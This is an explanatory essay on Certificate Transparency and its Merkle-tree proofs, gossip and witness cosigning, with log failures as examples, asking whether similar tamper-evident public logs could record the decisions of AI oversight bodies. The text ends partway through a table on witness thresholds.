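# Certificate Transparency and tamper-evident public logs as a way to hold AI oversight bodies to account

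## Certificates, the authorities that issue them, and the idea of a public log

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates behind secure websites. Engineers at Google designed it in late 2011, a few months after an intruder broke into a Dutch company called DigiNotar and forged certificates for Google and other sites. Anyone can read the logs and check that nothing has vanished from them. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject a website's certificate if it comes without evidence of logging. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of the logs, says more than 17 billion certificates have been logged since 2013.

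### Who vouches for a website

When a browser opens an "https" address, it encrypts its traffic with the website, but this is little use if the machine at the other end belongs to an impostor. To guard against this, the website presents a certificate, a small file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The public key is a long number that anyone can use to check that the other side holds a matching secret key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues and signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to put a random value into the domain's public address records.

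A browser's maker decides which certificate authorities the browser trusts. Chrome's list of trusted authorities is called its root store. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for inclusion, and an authority that breaks them can be removed. Users take no part in these decisions, and few could name the authority that issued their bank's website certificate.

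Nearly every authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. Google may get its certificates from one authority, but a browser will ordinarily accept a certificate for google.com from any of the others too. Cloudflare calls this "a castle with 150 doors". *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article by Laurie, one of the system's designers, put the number of authorities at several hundred. Choosing its own authority carefully doesn't protect a shop if hackers break into a different one. Before there were public logs, the shop would probably never have found out.

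### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries and issued certificates for Dutch government services as well as ordinary websites. According to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the break-in, an intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the part of the network that held the issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, and only because a newly repaired automated daily check found certificates that did not match the company's administrative records. They revoked the false certificates they could find, brought in an outside security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the problem.

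They had missed at least one, which was valid for every address ending in google.com, including Gmail. In August an attacker used it to intercept connections between Google and its users in Iran. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. That is a very rough guide to the number of people, since several can share an address and one person can use many. The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because it had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates. A browser without that check would have accepted the certificate, because DigiNotar was on the list and the signature was valid.

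Nobody knows how many false certificates there were. Fox-IT found 531 and described its list as incomplete. The log files were stored on the issuing servers, which the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Suspicious entries were therefore weak evidence that something had happened, and their absence could not help rule it out. DigiNotar could not have cleared its name, because an intruder or an employee could rewrite the only records.

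Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its list. In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla complained that the company had known about false certificates for six weeks, including some for one of Mozilla's own sites, and had kept quiet. "The integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy," wrote Johnathan Nightingale, Firefox's director of engineering, using the older name for web encryption. Mozilla had at first made an exception for certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's programme, because the Dutch government asked for one and gave assurances that those systems were safe. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurances, and Mozilla dropped the exception. According to Laurie, the loss of trust in DigiNotar's certificates stopped people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars, clearing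 customs electronically and purchasing electricity on the international market. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three pieces of cryptography do most of the work in what follows.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The logs use a function called SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Two people who each hold a copy of a million-page archive can therefore check that the copies are identical by comparing 64 characters over the phone.

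A digital signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer has two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check this by raising 16 to the third power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. If someone changes the message to "5", the check fails. With numbers this small anyone could work out the private key, so real RSA keys run to 2,048 bits or more, and signers normally sign a hash of the document rather than the document itself. A signature is also hard to disown, so if a log's operator signs two contradictory statements, anyone who holds both can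 prove it to others.

A commitment fixes a document without revealing it. Suppose an examiner has decided to refuse an application but may not announce the decision until June. For now, she can add a long random number to the text of the decision and publish a hash of the result. In June she releases the text and the number, and anyone can hash them together and compare. If she had changed the refusal to an approval, the hashes would differ. Without the random number, a reader could learn the decision early by hashing the words "refused" and "approved" and seeing which one matched. The commitment doesn't force her to release the text or the number, and if she withholds both, the public has only a 64-character hash that doesn't reveal the decision.

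### From a published list to a log

Adam Langley, another of the Google engineers, argued for openness in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), a set of notes for a talk. A company's address and directors are generally public record, but its certificates were not, even though every browser relied on them. Having each authority publish a list of the certificates it issues works well enough against honest mistakes, but a dishonest authority, or an intruder who has taken one over, can leave a false certificate off the list.

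The browser has to refuse any certificate that comes without evidence that it has been published. The browser is the relying party, the field's term for whoever acts on the authority's statement and can reject it. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* points out that if relying parties don't check, nothing makes the authority publish every certificate it issues.

Laurie and Langley (2011) first described the idea in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, dated 22 November 2011, two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy. They wanted to make it impossible, "or at least very difficult", for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the full specification, *Certificate Transparency*, as RFC 6962 in June 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling,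 2021) formally replaced it, but Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* still accepts logs built to the 2013 specification, alongside those built to a newer design.

The system has four roles:

- The **authority** issues certificates and sends them to logs.
- The **log** is an ordered public list to which its operator can only add. The operator does not judge whether a certificate is genuine. It does insist that each one trace back to a recognised authority, which keeps out spam and shows whom to blame.
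- The **monitor** reads every new entry and looks for certificates that should not exist. Anyone can run one, and some monitors email a domain's owner whenever a new certificate for the domain turns up.
- The **browser** rejects certificates that lack evidence of logging.

### One certificate's route

When the owner of example.com asks an authority for a certificate, the authority first confirms that the owner controls the domain. The certificate must contain the log's receipt as evidence of logging, because the designers had ruled out both upgrading every web server and having browsers consult a third party on each visit, which is slow and which many networks block. But the receipt covers the contents of the certificate, so each would have to exist before the other.

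A precertificate solves this problem. It has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a deliberate defect (called a "poison extension" in the specification) that makes browsers reject it. The authority signs the precertificate and submits it to several logs. Laurie and colleagues treat that signature as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so an authority that signs a false precertificate is as much at fault as one that issues a false certificate.

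Each log then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. Google's engineers had first planned for the log to return proof that the certificate was already in the list. However, when a log runs in several data centres, they must all agree on the order of entries, and according to Laurie that could take hours or even days when something broke. Certificate authorities would not wait that long to serve a customer, so the log returns a promise instead, which it can sign almost immediately. The maximum merge delay is usually 24 hours, which gives operators time to fix faults, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency. Logs of the newer design add the entry before returning the SCT, typically within seconds, and Chrome allows them a merge delay of at most one minute.

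The authority now copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the owner of example.com. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks the authority's signature and then the SCTs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs if the certificate lasts 180 days or less and from three if it lasts longer, and at least two separate operators must run those logs. Someone who wants to use a false certificate in secret therefore has to control both an authority and more than one log operator.

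Meanwhile, each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that makes any later deletion or change detectable. Monitors then find the new entry. If the owner of example.com requested the certificate, no one needs to do anything more.

### Visible afterwards, still possible

If the owner had not asked for the certificate, the system has done its job, which is only to make a false certificate visible after it has been issued. Certificate Transparency does not prevent anyone from issuing one. A false certificate goes into a log as easily as a true one, receives its SCTs, and works in every browser until somebody objects. Under the 2013 design, it can also be in use for up to the full merge delay before anyone can see it in the log.

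If all this had existed in July 2011, browsers would have rejected the false Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had logged it, and Google could have seen it about a day after it was logged. In reality, seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the forum post.

That comparison makes the system look a little better than it is, because Google watches closely for certificates in its own name. Educated Guesswork expects false certificates for big sites to be discovered but thinks that those for small sites "could easily go unnoticed", since small owners often don't know which certificates they have requested. An owner who does notice a false certificate can only complain. Laurie and colleagues' specification doesn't cover the remedy. The authority may revoke the certificate or refuse to, and a browser maker can remove the authority from its list.

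Stopping false certificates altogether would be better, but Educated Guesswork argues that this is very hard because outsiders cannot directly verify an authority's finding about who owns a name. Rules that a machine could enforce would also leave no room for judgment. An owner who loses the keys to a domain needs someone with the discretion to give it back, and anyone with that discretion can abuse it.

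The same is true of a national or international body that inspects AI developers and may exempt some of them from the rules. Could it record its inspections and exemptions in a public log, so that outsiders could detect a missing or backdated record? If so, who would refuse to act on a decision that wasn't in the log, as a browser refuses an unlogged certificate?

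## What an append-only log can prove

A public log makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent it. The operator owns the disks and can delete an entry at any time, and so can anyone who breaks in, just as DigiNotar's intruder could rewrite its records. But the deletion leaves evidence, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle.

A tree head is the signed top hash and size of a log at one moment. A log is tamper-evident if anyone who has kept an earlier tree head can tell whether the operator has since changed, removed or reordered any of the entries it covered. Detecting tampering therefore depends on someone keeping the old tree head and someone running the check.

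### Chains and trees

The simplest structure that meets this definition is a hash chain. The operator hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on everything before it. A reader who wrote down Monday's last hash can combine it with Tuesday's entries in the same way and check whether the result matches Tuesday's last hash. It won't match if the operator has altered an entry from Monday or earlier and recalculated the chain.

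A hash chain requires readers to download too much data when the log is large. According to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, existing certificate logs take in roughly 300 certificates a second, which comes to about 26 million a day. To check one day's additions to a chain, a phone would need at least a 32-byte hash for each certificate, or more than 800 megabytes in total. To confirm that a particular certificate is in the log, the reader would need the hash of every later entry. A chain would work for a small register that its readers download in full, but it is impractical for certificate logs.

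They use a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis. In a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry separately, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. In the diagram, h(3) is the hash of entry 3, and h(1–4) is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

```
                      h(1–8)
                /                \
          h(1–4)                  h(5–8)
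         /      \                /      \
     h(1–2)    h(3–4)        h(5–6)    h(7–8)
     /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
   h(1) h(2) h(3) h(4)     h(5) h(6) h(7) h(8)
```

The bottom row and the rows above it follow different rules:

- For a leaf, the operator puts a byte with the value 0 in front of the entry: h(3) = SHA-256(0, entry 3).
- For an inner node, the operator puts a byte with the value 1 in front of the two hashes below: h(3–4) = SHA-256(1, h(3), h(4)).

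Without the extra byte, someone could join h(3) and h(4) into a 64-byte string and present it as an entry. Its leaf hash would be h(3–4), which is already in the tree. Doing this for all four pairs would give four fake entries with the same top hash as the eight real ones. With the two prefixes, a leaf and an inner node never have the same hash input. Laurie and colleagues call this property second preimage resistance, which means that nobody can find a different list that leads to a given top hash.

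The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as the tree head.

### Two proofs by hand

Suppose a reader has a copy of entry 3 and the tree head for size eight, and wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The reader then does the following:

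1. Hash entry 3 with the leaf rule, which gives h(3).
2. Hash h(3) with h(4), which gives h(3–4).
3. Hash h(1–2) with h(3–4), which gives h(1–4).
4. Hash h(1–4) with h(5–8), and compare the result with the signed top hash.

If the computed hash matches the signed value, entry 3 is in the log, and the reader has confirmed this without looking at the other seven entries. To pass off an absent certificate as entry 3, an operator would need other hashes that still lead to the signed value, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

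Doubling the log adds one row to the tree and one hash to the proof. The proof's length is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, which is 3 hashes for eight entries, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that many logs held more than two billion certificates by September 2025. At two billion, a proof takes 31 hashes and fits in a kilobyte.

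A consistency proof shows that the current log begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the reader saved a tree head when the log had six entries. Six is not a power of two, so the operator had split the list at four, the largest power of two below it. The old top hash was the hash of h(1–4) and h(5–6). To show that today's eight entries begin with the same six, the operator sends h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8).

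1. Hash h(1–4) with h(5–6), and compare the result with the saved top hash from size six.
2. Hash h(5–6) with h(7–8), which gives h(5–8).
3. Hash h(1–4) with h(5–8), and compare the result with the new top hash.

Both comparisons use the same h(1–4) and h(5–6), so the reader can detect a changed entry. Suppose the operator has replaced entry 2 since the reader's last visit, which changes h(1–4). If the operator sends the old value, the first comparison works but the second fails, and if the operator sends the new value, the first fails. In general, the number of hashes in the proof is at most one more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, so 32 hashes are enough to link any earlier state of a two-billion-entry log to the present one.

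Software that uses such a log needs to store only one tree head at a time. In the routine that *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes, the program requests a consistency proof before replacing the saved tree head with a newer one, and it must "fail loudly" if the proof is invalid.

### The bit that ended Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021 a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor, described the failure in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a top hash that differed from the one DigiCert had signed for a log of that size. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, where the hash of the certificate was missing from the tree.

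DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the tree head. Ayer checked this by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time until a result fitted the tree. In hexadecimal, the correct hash starts with b7 and the one in the tree with b6, and the other 62 characters are the same. On the log operators' mailing list, Ayer suggested that the most likely cause was a hardware error from "a cosmic ray or the like".

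DigiCert could not repair the damage. It would have needed a certificate that produces the faulty hash to make the entry match the tree, and nobody knows how to find one. Changing the tree instead would have meant signing a second top hash for a size DigiCert had already signed, which a log operator must never do. Ayer contrasted this with an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, whose operator had been serving entries that didn't match the signed tree and only had to start serving the right ones.

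So one wrong bit among 65 million entries made the log unusable. Website visitors noticed nothing, because certificates carry SCTs (the signed promises of inclusion) from several logs, and browsers could still rely on the others.

The log's tamper evidence worked in that an outsider found a tiny discrepancy, proved it and located it without any help from the operator. But the alarm would have been the same if DigiCert had falsified a record. Because only one bit changed, it is very unlikely that someone swapped in another certificate. That would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find a certificate whose hash is one bit away from a given value. The hashes can't rule out that an employee flipped the bit on purpose, though, perhaps to get the log shut down. That seems far-fetched only because of what people know about motives and memory chips.

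Past log failures also suggest that an alarm is probably the result of a mistake. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Two came from cosmic rays and one from a security compromise. Most of the others came from software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree, or from database problems. Because mistakes are so common, a dishonest operator can always claim to have made one.

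Chrome's rules for logs mostly don't depend on the operator's intent. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, gives the standard as 99% availability but 100% correctness. Under that standard, an honest operator can lose a log because of a faulty memory chip, which is tolerable when other logs can take over. But an oversight body with a single log of its own decisions would have to start again after a flipped bit and ask the public to believe that the error was an accident.

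### From databases to plain files

A log built to the 2013 specification, RFC 6962, is usually a large database behind a server that looks up hashes and assembles each proof a reader requests. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) describes running such logs at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues most of the web's certificates. Its logs cost an amount "approaching seven figures" a year to run in the cloud. Each one covers six months' worth of certificates and takes up 7 to 10 terabytes, and a test log failed when it reached its database's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the servers. Limiting their download speed kept the servers running but made the monitors slower to find false certificates.

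The newer design, usually called static or tiled, uses files instead of a database that readers query. The operator cuts the tree into files called tiles, which hold 256 hashes each, and stores the certificates in batches of 256. Readers fetch the files they need and work out the proofs themselves. Because the log only grows, a full tile never changes, so any ordinary web cache can keep a copy. The downloads are somewhat larger, however. For a log of 100 million records, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* puts a typical proof at about 24 kilobytes of tiles, compared with less than 1 kilobyte for a ready-made proof.

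Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who led the design, runs a static log called Tuscolo on a single server. In *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (2025), he put the total cost at £7,760 ($10,350) a year, which covers £500 a month for hosting and support plus the £5,250 price of the hardware spread over its life. By April 2026 the log was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of disk space, according to his *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026).

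The two bills are not strictly comparable, because Let's Encrypt's covers several logs on a commercial cloud, while Tuscolo runs on refurbished hardware in a rented rack. MerkleMap, which runs a searchable database of more than 18 billion certificates, calculated in *Static Certificate Transparency* that storing 20 terabytes in a database costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price. It estimated that the bill shouldn't exceed $200,000 even with big machines and several copies, and that it would be under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If that is right, much of the saving comes from leaving an expensive cloud, and Let's Encrypt could have saved that part without a new design.

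MerkleMap also complained that a reader can no longer send a static log the hash of a certificate and get back a proof, and that the design spread through Chrome's market power, bypassing the usual standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It also objected that Valsorda's software, Sunlight, accepts a string of 32 zero bytes as the seed for a log's secret key, so a corrupted file could leave a log with a key that anyone can guess. MerkleMap refuses to monitor logs that run on Sunlight. It is not a neutral judge, because it has its own log software of the older kind.

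The objection about lookups is the weaker one, because SCTs from static logs state the entry's position, and a reader who knows the position can assemble the proof. MerkleMap may well be right about cost. But the strongest argument for static logs is reliability, and Ayer's tally supports it. Ayer recommended that logs finish adding a certificate before returning an SCT, store data in tiles, and use software that tolerates configuration mistakes, which would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures.

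Static logs can still break. IPng, a small independent operator, had to retire one of its first static logs in September 2025, about two weeks after launch, because a software bug had put incorrect data in two of the tree's entries.

Browser makers made the change gradually. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025), Chrome's team agreed to count SCTs from static logs as long as at least one other SCT came from an old-style log. In November, DeBlasio's *Discussion* (2025) proposed dropping that condition in mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and scheduled them to shut down on 28 February 2026. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) showed that Let's Encrypt began to prefer static logs for its own certificates on 27 March. At that time, the other large authorities still mostly used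 logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, and Apple still required one SCT from an old-style log.

Making logs cheaper to run can also make collusion harder, because more organisations can afford to operate them. Ristić noted that five organisations' logs held most of the world's certificates in September 2025. With fewer operators, it is easier for an authority to collude with the operators of the logs it uses.

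### When a log closes

Operators split logs by certificate expiry date, so that a log labelled 2025h2 holds certificates that expire in the second half of 2025, and close each log after its period has passed. Laurie and colleagues describe an orderly way to close one. The operator announces the closure, stops accepting submissions, waits until every promised entry is in the tree, and publishes a final tree head. The operator can then destroy the signing key, but should keep the log readable until its certificates have expired or are available in other logs.

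DigiCert switched off a log called CT1 on 4 January 2022. According to the discussion under O'Brien's *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (2022), the log came back a week later for about two hours with 1,780 new entries, all dated 4 January. DigiCert had signed SCTs for these entries but shut the log down before adding them to the tree, so for seven days valid SCTs were in circulation for entries that no monitor could see. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley replied that there didn't seem to be any documented practice for retiring a log. The company turned CT1 back on for several days so that monitors could catch up. Google's copy of the log still lacked the entries, and Ayer eventually attached them to an email.

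Logs also lose data. DeBlasio's *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022) reports that two of DigiCert's other Yeti logs had database failures in 2022 that it could not recover from. A tree head shows that data is missing but can't restore it. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* explains that ordinary backups don't solve this, because restoring last night's backup would erase everything the operator has signed since, and outsiders would see that the log had reverted to an earlier state.

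Once a log has closed, though, copies are easy to trust. In *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025), Valsorda describes packing an old DigiCert log of 90,785,920 entries into six zip files and putting them on the Internet Archive. Each file includes the signed tree head and enough hashes to check its contents, so it doesn't matter who kept the copy or where a reader found it. Finding someone to store the copies is harder. Google announced in January 2026 (Boneff, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*) that it would turn off its own copies of old logs and refer readers to the Internet Archive. The same month, a closed part of Tuscolo proved too large for the Archive, which limits each item to 1,100 gigabytes. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), Valsorda offered it instead as a torrent, which stays available only as long as someone keeps sharing the files, and asked for ideas about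 where to store it long term.

Few people need a certificate after it expires, and a proposed successor design, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), would let operators prune long-expired entries. But a record of an inspection or exemption could matter for decades, so whoever keeps such records in a log would have to arrange and pay for their preservation separately.

### What the proofs leave open

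An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in a particular log, and a consistency proof shows that the log has only been added to. These proofs don't establish that everyone sees the same log, because an operator can maintain two logs, each with valid proofs, and show them to different people (a split view).

The proofs also can't show that the log is complete, because they can't reveal a decision that nobody submitted. Nothing in this design proves that a search has returned every relevant entry, either. An operator could offer a search page that leaves out embarrassing results, and every result it did return would still come with a valid inclusion proof. For this reason, Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* advises anyone who checks a log's contents to download every entry, including those that don't concern them.

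Finally, "Lies can also be recorded in logs", as Transparency.dev puts it, and who can spot them depends on the subject. A public log for the programming language Go lists each version of a software package with its hash, and anyone can check that no version appears with two different hashes. Only a domain's owner can say for sure whether a certificate request was genuine. If an entry states that an inspector spent three days at a laboratory and found nothing wrong, the inspector and the laboratory's staff are best placed to contradict it, but they may not want to.

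## Showing different people different logs: gossip and witnesses

An operator working with a dishonest certificate authority could use a split view to show a false certificate to their target while leaving it out of the version that monitors read. An oversight body could do the same with an exemption by showing it to the exempt company's suppliers and hiding it from the press.

### Two users, two tree heads

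Suppose Ana and Ben each saved a tree head when a log had six entries. The operator then makes two versions of the log. Entry 7 is a false certificate for Ana's bank in her version and a genuine certificate for a bakery in Ben's. Entry 8 is the same in both. The operator signs a tree head for each version, and both users ask for a consistency proof.

Ana receives h(1–4), h(5–6) and a hash that covers her entries 7 and 8. The first two combine to give the top hash she saved at size six, and all three combine to give the new one the operator signed for her. Ben's proof works the same way, except that his third hash gives the different top hash the operator signed for him. Both checks pass because both versions begin with the same six entries. Ana can even get a valid inclusion proof for the false certificate.

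The operator can maintain both versions indefinitely by adding every later certificate to each. But it can never move Ana to Ben's version, because all her later tree heads must cover the false certificate, which his version lacks. The operator therefore has to recognise her on every visit and serve her the same version. If one of Ben's tree heads ever reaches her, her software will request a consistency proof that doesn't exist.

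### Evidence the operator cannot disown

If Ana and Ben compare tree heads, they will find two different top hashes for a log of eight entries. An operator must never sign two top hashes for the same size, so the two signed tree heads prove misconduct. Ana and Ben can give them to a browser maker, a court or a newspaper, and anyone with the log's public key can check the signatures without the operator's help.

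The operator could still say that someone stole the key. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that a thief could show false logs to chosen victims without the operator's knowledge. The two tree heads prove that someone used the key to sign contradictory statements, but not who did. A browser maker can stop trusting the log whoever signed them.

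Tree heads of different sizes are harder to compare. If Ana's covers eight entries and Ben's covers ten, the hashes should differ, and the difference is suspicious only if the operator fails to supply a consistency proof. An operator without one can return an error, which Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, warn that outsiders may be unable to tell from a network fault. Ben can get around this by downloading all ten entries and computing the top hash of the first eight. If it doesn't match Ana's, the ten entries and the two signed tree heads prove that the operator showed them different logs.

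### Gossip, and why browsers never took it up

All this depends on Ana and Ben comparing tree heads, either directly or through somebody else. In the original design of Certificate Transparency, all users were expected to "gossip with each other" by a method left to a later document. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) calls this "vigorous handwaving". Nordberg and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a draft of more than 50 pages that offered three methods.

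One method, called STH pollination, shares tree heads through websites. A browser leaves the tree heads it has seen with the sites it visits and picks up some that other visitors left. Auditors also collect tree heads from the sites and ask for consistency proofs. An operator could track someone by giving them a tree head that nobody else has and watching for it on other sites. The draft therefore tells browsers to ignore tree heads more than 14 days old, and to ignore logs that issue more than one an hour. That leaves at most 336 usable tree heads per log, few enough that many people will share each one.

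In SCT feedback, the browser keeps the certificates and SCTs it receives from a website and returns them to the same website on later visits, and the website forwards them to auditors. Someone who intercepts Ana's connection to her bank can keep the false certificate from reaching the bank for a while, but the interception will presumably end one day, and her browser will then send the evidence to the real bank. The bank learns little about her that it didn't already know, since she is visiting it anyway. The method doesn't help visitors to sites that haven't installed the software, and Nordberg and colleagues expected that some sites wouldn't install it.

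A browser could also report everything directly to an auditor whom the user trusts. This is the simplest arrangement, but it reveals the most about the user because the reports amount to a browsing history. According to the draft, it would probably be rare among ordinary users and more suitable for web crawlers, which have no privacy to protect.

Whatever the method, the people who gossip have to form a connected network, where two people are linked if they compare tree heads directly or through a website. If Ana's version conflicts with Ben's and a chain of links joins them, two neighbours somewhere along the chain hold conflicting versions and will notice when they compare. If no chain joins them, the operator can give Ana's group one version and Ben's group another, and every comparison within each group will match. A dishonest go-between can also break a chain by passing on the wrong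 tree heads. To withstand f dishonest members, the network has to stay connected after any f members are removed.

Anyone who controls Ana's internet connection can cut her off from everyone else, and is also best placed to use a false certificate against her. Syta and colleagues note that if she never leaves that network, she may never find out about the false certificate. To make gossip harder to block, the gossip draft has browsers send messages over connections they have already opened, so a censor would have to disrupt ordinary browsing too.

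The IETF abandoned the draft, and according to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have implemented gossip. Browsers have no ordinary way to find and talk to one another, and privacy was a worse problem. To check that an operator has kept the promise in an SCT, a browser has to request an inclusion proof, and the request reveals to the operator which site the user is visiting. Chrome's developers worked on sending these requests through the internet's address-lookup system, so that the log would see only the user's internet provider, but they seem to have dropped the idea. IETF's *AD Review* of an earlier version of the draft describes another privacy leak, in which a browser picks up an SCT in one place and returns it from another without the user visiting the site again, which links the two locations. The 2018 version forbids sending feedback in the background.

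Another option was to let the browser's maker compare tree heads. Ayer's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) reports that early that year Google's servers were collecting tree heads, checking them for consistency and distributing them through Chrome's update system. Ayer thought this arguably didn't weaken security, since Chrome's users already trust Google to supply the program. Emily Stark, who worked on Chrome's side of the system, also expected centralisation, and Stark's *Certificate Transparency: a bird's-eye view* suggests that a handful of browser makers could gossip with one another and pass the results to their users. But Educated Guesswork reported that by the end of 2023 browsers did essentially nothing to fetch or double-check tree heads. Chrome instead audits a small sample of SCTs. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency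 and Variants* (2026), this lets outsiders blame a dishonest log but doesn't stop it from hiding a certificate.

Most of these obstacles arise because there are so many browsers and because what people read on the web is sensitive. A log of official decisions might have a few hundred regular readers, many of them newspapers or parliamentary offices that don't mind who knows they are reading it. These readers could compare tree heads by email. Certificate monitors are in a similar position, and getting them to gossip should not be very difficult, according to Educated Guesswork.

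### Witnesses

Gossip can expose a split view only after someone has acted on it, so Syta and colleagues proposed a check that happens first. An authority sends each statement to a group of independent witnesses and collects their signatures, and users' software rejects any statement that doesn't have enough of them. The signatures come with the statement, so the software can check them without contacting anyone. This avoids the privacy problem and works even if an attacker controls the user's internet connection. To get a false statement accepted, the attacker would need the authority's key and enough of the witnesses' keys, or would have to show the statement to an honest witness and risk exposure.

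To guard against a split view, a witness only needs to check that the operator signs entries in sequence and doesn't rewrite history. It isn't expected to know whether a certificate is genuine.

In 2015, Syta and colleagues found that attaching a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 participants. Their system, CoSi, passes signatures up a tree of servers and merges them into one signature, typically smaller than 100 bytes. On a test network with 200-millisecond round trips, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Adding CoSi to the Certificate Transparency log software required a 315-line change.

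Today's witnesses are far fewer, and they just add their signatures one after another. They follow a set of shared specifications called C2SP, which lets the same witness serve many different logs:

1. The log's operator signs a new tree head and sends it to the witness, with a consistency proof from the last tree head that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof, and refuses to sign if either is wrong.
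3. The witness saves the new tree head in place of the old one and returns its own signature, with the time.
4. The operator attaches the witnesses' signatures to the tree head and supplies it to users along with their inclusion proofs.

The witness doesn't need to read the entries, and it stores only one tree head per log.

Witnesses can prevent conflicting versions of the log but not out-of-date ones. If the log has eight entries and the operator keeps giving Ben the tree head for six, everything he sees is valid and consistent, and he never learns of entry 7. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda describes a demonstration log of encryption keys whose monitoring tool would at first have accepted an old tree head. Fifteen more lines of code fixed this by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures. The operator then has to keep obtaining fresh signatures even when nothing has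 changed, and Valsorda's log publishes a new tree head at least once a day.

### How many signatures are enough

One witness's signature shows only that this witness saw a consistent history. The operator could get Ana's version signed by one witness and Ben's by another, even if both witnesses are honest. To rule this out, users' software must require enough signatures that any two sets of signers share an honest witness.

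Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of signatures the software requires, and f the number of dishonest witnesses, who will sign anything. Suppose the software accepts two conflicting tree heads.

1. Each has at least k signatures, which makes at least 2k in total.
2. There are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both.
3. An honest witness signs only a tree head that extends the last one it signed, so it can't have signed both. Every witness who did is dishonest, and there are only f of those.
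4. Therefore 2k − n is at most f.

If 2k is greater than n + f, step 4 is false, so two conflicting tree heads cannot both pass.

With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, any two sets of seven share at least four members. If three witnesses are dishonest, 2k is 14 and n + f is 13, so the rule holds. The three can sign both versions, but each version still needs four honest signatures. That requires eight honest witnesses, and there are only seven. If four witnesses are dishonest, both sides of the inequality are 14 and the protection fails. The four sign both versions, the operator shows each version to a different three of the six honest witnesses, and each version gets seven signatures.

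A higher threshold protects against more dishonest witnesses, but a few witnesses can then halt the log by going offline or refusing to sign.

| Signatures required, out of ten | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Missing witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
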